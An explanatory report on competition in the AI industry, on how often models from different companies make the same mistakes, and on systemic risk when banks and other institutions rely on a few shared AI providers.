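Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in the four-company example.

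Under their 2023 guidelines, US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The previous threshold was 2,500, so a market that scores 3,000 is well above both. When two companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, so a merger between the two smallest companies in the example would add 2 × 20 × 10, or 400 points. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

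Complete lists of market shares are rare in AI, but a few known shares are enough to calculate a minimum. The figures for GPUs and cloud computing come from the OECD, and those for generative AI from Korinek and Vipra:

| Market | Known shares | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2023 | Nvidia 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | Three largest companies 74% in total | about 1,825 |
| Generative AI by seller, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | 2,470 |
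| Generative AI by model developer, end of 2023 | OpenAI 69%, Google 7% | 4,810 |

The minimum score for cloud computing is based on an equal split of the three companies' combined 74 per cent, since an unequal split would give a higher score.

The last two rows describe the same sales. Microsoft sold AI products under its own name, but they ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The market was as concentrated as one with four equal companies when sales are counted by seller, and as one with two when they are counted by developer. A customer who bought Microsoft's AI to check OpenAI's would have been using OpenAI's models for both.

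### Why the market might concentrate

Training a model is expensive, but each further answer costs little, so a company's average cost per answer falls as it sells more. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one more cent. A company that sells 10 billion answers spends an average of 11 cents on each, and one that sells 100 billion spends 2 cents. The larger company can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one. Partly for this reason, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, thought the market had features of a natural monopoly, which one company can serve more cheaply than several.

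This advantage shrinks as demand grows. A company that sold 500 billion answers would spend 1.2 cents on each, only 0.8 cents less than the company selling 100 billion. A large market can therefore support several developers, unless training costs grow as fast as sales.

Anthropic's recent accounts fit the pattern of falling average costs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was about 4.3 times as high. This spending per dollar of revenue therefore fell from roughly $1.70 to 57 cents. More efficient chips and models may explain part of the fall.

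A shortage of chips also favours large companies, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill can choose whom to serve. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and few start-ups could promise suppliers anything comparable.

Users supply developers with data as well as money. When people correct a model or give up on a conversation, they show its developer where it fails. Fixing those failures attracts more users, who supply more data. So far this loop has not kept any developer's models the most capable for long.

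Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers, may be a greater obstacle to competition. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and puts them in its own products. It has also invested in Anthropic, which buys computing power from Google and competes with its models. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on a January 2025 US Federal Trade Commission staff report about deals that give cloud companies a stake in the developers they supply. These deals tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

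Such a stake does not necessarily bring control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners, and its founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A supplier can still influence a developer through the price and supply of computing power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not measure these ties, so it counts Google and Anthropic as entirely separate.

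Programmes that give selected defenders the strongest AI can also strengthen large companies. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour established companies in cloud computing, operating systems and security. Project Glasswing, for example, gave Apple, Google and Microsoft a tool that most of their smaller competitors lacked.

### What keeps the market open

Open-weight models let a company sell AI services without paying to train a model. The developer still has to pay for the training, so it needs a reason to give the model away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta's first Llama model was clearly behind the leaders when it was released in February 2023, so Meta could attract users only by offering it openly. Meta could afford this because it made its money from advertising.

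Businesses seem to be using open-weight models more. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies, in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the companies' tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes), up from 23 per cent a year earlier. Their share of spending is probably much smaller because open-weight models are cheaper. If their tokens cost a fifth as much as other models' tokens, a third of all tokens would account for only 9 per cent of spending.

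The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. A secure monopolist would have had little reason to cut prices so much. However, AI agents use many more tokens than chatbots do. If the price of a token falls by 80 per cent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Low prices can also be part of an attempt to create a monopoly. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes discounts of up to 75 per cent as a bet that the price war will be temporary and the survivors will dominate. Customers benefit in the meantime, but we can't tell from falling prices alone whether the competition will last.

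Changing suppliers is easy when a program only sends text to a model and gets text back. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft and Meta both reduced their internal use of Claude over the past year and used more of their own AI to save money. Most customers don't have their own models, but they can choose another supplier.

Switching suppliers gets harder when a customer's staff and software rely on several products from one company. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent in late 2025. The OECD says that concerns about the security of agents could make switching even harder and lead customers to buy AI and protection together from one large supplier.

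### A prediction and what happened next

When Vipra and Korinek circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models and OpenAI had most of the sales. They found "a strong tendency towards market concentration" and thought the market might end up with only one or a few producers.

A year later, the same two economists described a market in a state of flux, in which 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. Passing an 18-month-old model is easier than matching the current leader, but several companies had nearly done that too. Korinek and Vipra used scores from LMSYS, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If one model scores Δ points more than another, the probability that people prefer its answer is:

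P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In September 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1,316, Google's 1,300 and Meta's, in fifth place, 1,266. People would therefore have preferred OpenAI's answer to Google's about 52 per cent of the time, and to Meta's about 57 per cent. The original GPT-4 scored 1,186, so people would have preferred OpenAI's newer model about 68 per cent of the time. The third-best model belonged to xAI, which Elon Musk founded only 17 months earlier.

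The economics in the 2023 draft were sound, but the technological lead it described disappeared within a year. Sales changed more slowly, and OpenAI still had many more users and much more revenue than its rivals in 2024. The draft had also allowed for a small group of producers, which is closer to what happened. The 2024 version keeps the argument about economies of scale but presents concentration as a possible future result. Because that prediction has no date, a few years of competition cannot refute it, but they do show that a company can quickly lose a large technical lead even when the economics favour it.

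### The market in 2026

The OECD tracks which models are the cheapest at their level of quality. Eight developers had such a model in April 2026, compared with two about three years earlier, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because the cost of entry keeps the number of leading companies small.

Some of the eight may be unable to build a system that could resist the most powerful AI. A small, cheap model can offer the best value at its price and still be far weaker than the strongest one. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held the overall lead in capability since early 2024. *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, names five people as effectively controlling the development of frontier models: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic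 and Google, Musk, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. For LeCun's kind of defence, the number of developers that matters is closer to three or five than to 47, although the best Chinese developers are only months behind.

Current market shares are much harder to establish, as the OECD acknowledges. Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than five times the estimate Korinek and Vipra cite for the entire generative AI market in 2023, which was $3 billion. Anthropic was then one of many companies in the "Others" category. Its current share can't be calculated without equally reliable figures for OpenAI, Google and the rest, but Anthropic did become a second large company while OpenAI had a commanding lead in sales.

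Anthropic may not keep growing so fast. Its revenue grew by about 145 per cent between the first and second quarters but by 47 per cent between the second and third, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

### What a financial bust could do

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

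His warning is plausible because AI developers have committed to buying so much computing power. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Rapid growth would make them manageable, but if growth stopped, a developer with no other business might have to sell itself. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the large cloud companies have enough money to withstand short-term losses and are among those best placed to gain in the end.

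Suppose the companies with 20 and 10 per cent of the market in the earlier example ran out of money and the largest company bought both. It would then have 70 per cent of the market and its only remaining rival would have 30, so the index would rise from 3,000 to 5,800. US authorities would normally presume that such a merger was harmful, but they make an exception when the company being bought is failing and there is no less harmful buyer. The rule is therefore weakest in a bust, when the most companies are for sale.

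A large company can also absorb a rival without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra note similar deals between Amazon and Adept, and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai.

But a bust could hurt the likely buyers too. The economist Paul Krugman reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 per cent from their peak. Those companies have invested billions in the developers that might fail. Nvidia is even more exposed to OpenAI. It has invested $30 billion in the company and guaranteed another $105 billion for OpenAI's data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia might have to, and it would then have less money to support other independent developers.

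Some writers hope that newcomers would benefit from what an AI bust left behind. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* points out that fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com boom later made internet access cheap, and suggests that unused data centres could do something similar for AI. But cables stay useful for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years, so newcomers would have to find money and customers quickly.

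Open-weight models could be a more lasting benefit of the AI boom. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an AI bust may not spread benefits as widely as earlier busts did, but open-weight models could support later innovation if regulation helped. A defender could keep using an open-weight model after its developer closed, but someone else would have to train the next one.

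## Do models from different companies fail in the same way?

Having several competing AI companies gives people several chances to stop a harmful system only if the companies' models fail at different times. But models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much comes from questions that are hard for any model.

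A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. The chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both wrong if each is wrong 10% of the time | Both wrong if each is wrong 1% of the time |
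|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation multiplies joint failures more when models are more accurate. At a correlation of 0.6, two models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time fail together about six times as often as independent models would, and about 60 times as often if each is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

If both models copy one shared answer on a fraction ρ of tasks and answer independently on the rest, they are both wrong through copying with probability ρp and through independent errors with probability (1 − ρ)p². Adding these probabilities gives the formula. If eight more models copied the same shared answers, all ten would still be wrong together 6 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.6, only slightly less often than two. The formula for two models always holds, but the figure for ten is only an illustration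 because real errors can overlap in other ways.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Relying on the same model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Staff at the two firms make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

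The numbers in this example are made up. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal nothing. A good ranking puts them in that order. A bad ranking lists Ben, then Cal, then Ana. Each firm's staff produce a bad ranking 30 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 15 per cent of the time.

If both firms rely on their staff, Ana goes without a job only when both overlook her, which happens 9 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, she goes without a job 15 per cent of the time. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does:

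| Average value of a firm's hire | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 5.25 |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get 5.25 each, although they would get 5.55 each if both relied on their staff. If only one firm went back to its staff, it would get 5.18, so neither has a reason to switch. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has a reason to use it.

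They proved that such a trap exists whenever rankings meet two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the next one down. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it makes their combined result worse. But the algorithm can't be too much better than people. If it overlooked Ana less than 9 per cent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it.

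Most of the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are small. In one case with three candidates, two firms' hires were worth about 4 per cent less in total than if both had used people to rank candidates. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since put a limit on the loss. In a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms that each pursue their own interest still hire candidates worth at least half as much as those hired in the best possible arrangement. In the proof, if firms hiring earlier have already taken at least half the value of the best arrangement's hires, that value counts towards the total. Otherwise, at least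 half was still available to the firms that would have hired those candidates in the best arrangement, and they could have got it by changing their source of advice. Since they chose not to change, their actual hires must be worth at least as much.

A possible loss of half is not very reassuring, and even this limit holds only if a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Otherwise, the loss has no limit. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary job applicants but much less so for attackers, who look for ways to make something harmful rank as safe.

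Firms can also reduce the harm while still sharing an algorithm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically if firms take into account that their rivals use the same ranking, instead of all pursuing the top-ranked candidates.

The example also applies to defence if we replace Ana with an attack that somebody needs to notice. If two independent guards each miss 30 per cent of attacks, 9 per cent get past both. Two copies of a better guard, which misses 15 per cent, still let 15 per cent through because they miss the same attacks.

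### Evidence from several hundred models

It takes measurement to tell whether models from different companies count as independent guards. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of data. The first, from a Stanford collection of test results called HELM, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. The second, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For the third, the researchers had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and they rated some of the pairs themselves for comparison.

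The researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random picking. Almost every pair matched more often than chance.

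These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not the correlation in the formula for joint failure. Both measures matter for security. A criminal who only wants to get past two guards needs both to be wrong, while one who wants two banks' models to approve the same false account number needs both to make the same mistake.

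Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair of models more alike. On HELM, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time if they came from different companies, and about 62 per cent if they came from the same one. The figure was about 74 per cent for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Higher accuracy therefore raised the figure much more than coming from the same company did.

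The Hugging Face results gave more support to buying from different suppliers. Two models' agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and another 7.6 points higher if they shared an underlying design, but only 5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the CV ratings, coming from the same company had no clear effect. These are associations, so they don't show that making a model more accurate causes it to share more mistakes with other models.

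A company's name can also be a poor guide to what a customer is buying. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20 per cent may include fair rejections.

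In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person. The firms were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. They were most successful when they used recent models from five companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this. Applicants who found work did better when firms shared a model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

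Shared errors also limit what people gain by averaging several models' answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Errors from different models had a correlation (ρ) of 0.59. Averaging *n* such estimates is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only about 1.65, and adding more could not raise this above 1.7. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than between families.

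There is less evidence about the most recent large models. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But the two models estimated only 34 numbers in one specialised statistical task, so this is weak evidence of how alike they are in general.

### Forecasting the same events

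Forecasts are a useful test because the right answer depends on what happens, not on who wrote the test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that didn't happen has an error of 0.7.

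The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, because Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025 for questions that had closed as early as 2019. As a check, Spiro excluded the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models gave the correct answer with more than 95 per cent confidence. The average correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss questions whose outcomes were in the training data of only one or two models. Forecasts of future events would avoid the problem.

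A larger difficulty is that every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome, so when something surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors. The models did much better than random numbers, so this is not the right baseline for them, but it shows that a correlation of 0.75 is weak evidence of similarity by itself.

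Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 according to an earlier study. A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to individual people who forecast the same 568 events.

All three models overestimated how likely events were, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. On average, GPT-4o's probabilities were 12 percentage points too high, Claude's 7 and Gemini's 14. Someone who checked one model's forecast against another's would not have noticed this bias. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was far more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models.

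The models may have learned some of their biases from people. Spiro divided the questions into five topics and found that the models were most biased on roughly the same topics as Metaculus users had been before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to establish this, but it is plausible because all three companies train their models on much of the same human writing.

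### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

Two models can tend to fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others, just as forecasters can all be wrong because the future surprised them all. Suppose two models take a test with 80 easy questions that neither ever gets wrong and 20 hard ones that each has a 50% chance of getting wrong, independently of the other. Each model gets 10 of the 100 questions wrong on average. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on one question on average. Instead, both are wrong on five on average, because all their errors fall among the same 20 questions. The formula for joint failure gives a correlation of 0.44, even though the models' errors on the hard questions are independent.

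Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that whether this counts as monoculture depends on the baseline for independence. A baseline that uses only the models' overall accuracy predicts one joint failure, four fewer than observed. If the baseline also accounts for difficulty, it predicts all five. Their challenge carries some weight because two of them helped build the case they are questioning. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring paper, and Garg was one of Kim's co-authors.

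A reanalysis of results from HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. If all questions were assumed to be equally difficult, models seemed strongly correlated, as earlier studies had found. When difficulty was allowed to vary, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

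However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method labels the affected questions as difficult, so it is least able to detect monoculture when all the models fail alike. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, they found almost no excess agreement. The similarity among these models became visible as the researchers added models from other companies, which got different questions wrong.

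Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. With two models, every question belongs to one of four types: both are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is. A baseline that included each question's type would predict every result, and no correlation would remain. Researchers cannot determine from statistics alone how much a baseline should be allowed to explain. Jo and colleagues recommend that they justify their choice of models, questions and baseline, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results.

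When the researchers did this themselves, the results for HELM were still inconclusive. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups, which seemed to match who had made the models and how, but did not match overall accuracy or subject knowledge. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

Kim's measure has a related weakness, which the original researchers acknowledged. Models can independently choose the same wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others. Suppose that on a four-option question, three quarters of the models that get it wrong choose the same tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that both got it wrong would match 59 per cent of the time even if they erred independently, almost exactly the average on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language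 Models* (2026) tries to correct for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is, then checking whether a pair agrees more than that estimate predicts.

The format of a test can also make models' errors similar. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) analysed 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern stayed with the letter rather than the answer. The pattern also depended heavily on one very small model. A shared preference for option C could make two models give the same wrong answers on a multiple-choice test without making them miss the same cyberattack.

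The choice of baseline matters less for deciding whether two guards are enough. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong together 5 per cent of the time whichever baseline is used, while a user who assumed independence would expect 1 per cent. The baseline does matter for choosing a remedy. If the failures come from a blind spot that certain models share, a model built differently could catch what they miss. If the task is hard for every possible model, a new supplier won't help, and the user needs better information or a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

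### What might restore diversity

Jon Kleinberg returned to the problem in November 2026 with *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper on when several models trained on the same dataset can fail almost independently. In one example of a shared mistake, every bank's model rejects a loan applicant who would repay. Such mistakes come from the data itself and from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples.

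The simplest remedy is to give each model separate data. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, three models trained on separate samples will all misjudge that applicant only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if each model needs a full-sized sample, three models need three times as much data.

When no more data is available, a developer can train two models on separate halves of what it has, though each will be less accurate. This can still be worthwhile. The paper shows that, in a simplified setting where a perfect rule exists, the two weaker models can be wrong at the same time less often than one stronger model used twice. The guaranteed improvement is modest and grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

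No training method can make up for missing information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays its loans but looks risky on paper. A random sample of 1,000 past borrowers has about a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may reject the group, however many models there are. With 5,000 borrowers, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of joint failure. Reducing γ from one in 100 to one in 10,000 could then require twice as much data.

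A new kind of cyberattack could be like that missing group. If no company's training data includes anything similar, guards from several companies may all miss it.

Mistakes that come from random choices are easier to separate. The researchers use training methods that are "replicable", meaning that a method nearly always reaches the same result from different samples if its random choices stay the same. The mistakes then depend mostly on those choices, so training again with new ones gives a model a fresh chance to be right, even on the same data. If *q* is the chance that one model misjudges an applicant, and ρ now stands for the chance that two samples lead to different results, then *k* models all misjudge the applicant with probability at most:

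(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples. If *q* is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, then for at least nine samples in ten, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8 per cent of the time. But replicable methods need far more data than ordinary ones, so separate samples need less data overall when there are only a few models.

These results are for yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has shown how well they apply to foundation models. Splitting the data would also probably make a leading developer's models less capable, because each would be trained on only half the available text. The developer could lose less capability by separating only the specialised data, for example by training two guards on different companies' records of past attacks. But the guards would still share any blind spots in the general model they were both built on.

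Users can also seek out existing models that differ from each other. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested which models' forecasts to combine on questions from a Metaculus competition for AI. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, so adding more of them helped little. The best combinations used models that were both accurate and different. xAI's Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less like the others'.

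The formula for joint failure also shows how much weaker a more independent guard can be and still make the better partner. For two models with different error rates, it becomes:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a guard misses 10 per cent of attacks. If a second guard also misses 10 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4 per cent of attacks get past both. With a second guard that misses 20 per cent but has a correlation of only 0.1, just 3.2 per cent do. At that lower correlation, even a second guard that missed 45 per cent would be slightly better than the one that misses 10 per cent but makes similar errors to the first.

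The drawback appears when the guards disagree. If either guard can raise the alarm, the weaker one adds its false alarms to the stronger one's. If both must agree before anyone acts, the system misses whatever the weaker guard misses. An operator who can't investigate many false alarms may therefore be better off with the more accurate pair.

Another option is to get more varied answers from one model. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers to everyday requests they preferred, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. People's values varied widely, but the models' usual answers in English matched only 41 per cent of their preferences. Only 15 per cent of sets of four ordinary answers from a model included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for four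 answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Answers from one model prompted in this way were more useful for teaching AI about people's differing preferences than ordinary answers from all 21 models.

This takes far fewer resources than training a new model, and it shows that a model can give more varied answers than it usually does. But several answers about faith or family can all be reasonable, whereas a program either contains malicious code or doesn't. A guard that has to give four different verdicts on the same program will get some wrong, and someone still has to work out which. A prompt also can't supply knowledge of an attack that the model has never learned to recognise.

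## What happens when many institutions depend on the same AI providers?

Even models from different companies share some mistakes, and many institutions rely on the same few suppliers, so one problem can reach all of these institutions at once. Regulators have studied this risk closely in finance because banks depend on one another for payments and loans, so trouble at one can spread to the rest.

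A system-wide failure could begin in three ways:

1. A shared provider stops working, and every institution that needs it loses the service at the same time.
2. The service keeps running, but it has a flaw or an attacker has tampered with it, so everyone who uses it gets bad results.
3. Nothing is broken, but many institutions' AI systems react to the same event in the same way and together make it worse.

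Unlike an outage, which people notice within minutes, a flaw in a model can go unnoticed for years. Institutions can also react in similar ways without sharing a provider, as long as their AI systems behave alike. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that concentrated suppliers could become too big to fail and that widespread use of AI could lead to herding.

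### How far banks share suppliers

For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed 118 firms. Three quarters of them already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Firms also named their three main suppliers of cloud computing and of models. The three cloud companies named most often accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud suppliers named. For models, the top three accounted for 44 per cent, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

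These are shares of mentions, so they don't show how many firms a single failure would affect. Suppose ten banks each name three model suppliers, and the three most popular suppliers get 13 of the 30 mentions, or 43 per cent. The most popular supplier could serve anywhere from five to all ten of the banks. The shares also give equal weight to a bank that uses a model for one small experiment and a bank that couldn't operate without one.

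Firms in the survey rated only 16 per cent of their AI applications as highly important. Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of applications, and firms rated 12 per cent of those as highly important, so highly important uses of foundation models made up only about 2 per cent of all applications. Another 2 per cent made decisions entirely by themselves. The failure of a foundation model in 2024 would therefore have inconvenienced many more firms than it endangered.

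AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate how much banks rely on it now. The firms expected dependence on critical suppliers to increase systemic risk more than anything else over the following three years. Nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outsiders had built it.

The ECB returned to the subject in a paper on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper says banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, one bank's credit-scoring tool and another's fraud detector might both run on the same company's model. Banks are also exposed through the companies they lend to. A bank that used no AI could still lose money if most of its borrowers took orders through the same AI service and that service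 failed for a month. The paper calls for better data on who uses which AI, without which regulators can only guess how far a failure would spread.

### When a shared provider stops working

Suppose ten banks use the same AI service to check payments for fraud, and the service stops working. Each bank has to hold the payments it can't check or let them through. If it lets them through, criminals may steal from its customers. If it holds them, a builder doesn't get paid and so can't pay a timber merchant, whose own bank may not use AI at all.

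The disruption can last longer than the outage. Suppose one of these banks receives 60,000 payments an hour. The AI can check 80,000 an hour, but staff filling in during an outage can check only 2,000. After a three-hour outage, 174,000 payments are waiting. If staff then return to their other work, the AI can clear only 20,000 of the waiting payments an hour while keeping up with new ones, so the bank needs almost nine more hours to catch up.

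Banks are already vulnerable to this kind of failure because they have moved work to cloud companies. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) warned that some of the critical functions banks have outsourced to a handful of cloud providers are difficult or impossible to replace. An attack on a provider could therefore spread to banks that the attacker had not targeted.

The best-known precedent from ordinary software is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and a faulty update crashed its customers' computers. The company withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Each one needed manual repair, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), which Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic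 Risk Board (ESRB). The ESRB, which monitors the EU's financial system, cites estimates in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the failure cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The failure did so much damage because large organisations such as airlines, hospitals and banks used CrowdStrike on machines they couldn't do without. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm its failure would do.

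In some ways, an AI outage should be easier to recover from than the CrowdStrike failure. Most customers reach a model over the internet, so the provider can restore the service for everyone at once, without anyone visiting each machine. Many banks could also manage without AI for a day if they still employed people who knew how to do the work. The CrowdStrike failure is a useful guide to AI outages, but much less useful for understanding flawed models or models that react in similar ways. It was obvious immediately because computers crashed, whereas a faulty model can keep approving bad loans without anyone noticing. AI systems that trade shares can also respond to each other's sales by selling more, which crashed computers can't do.

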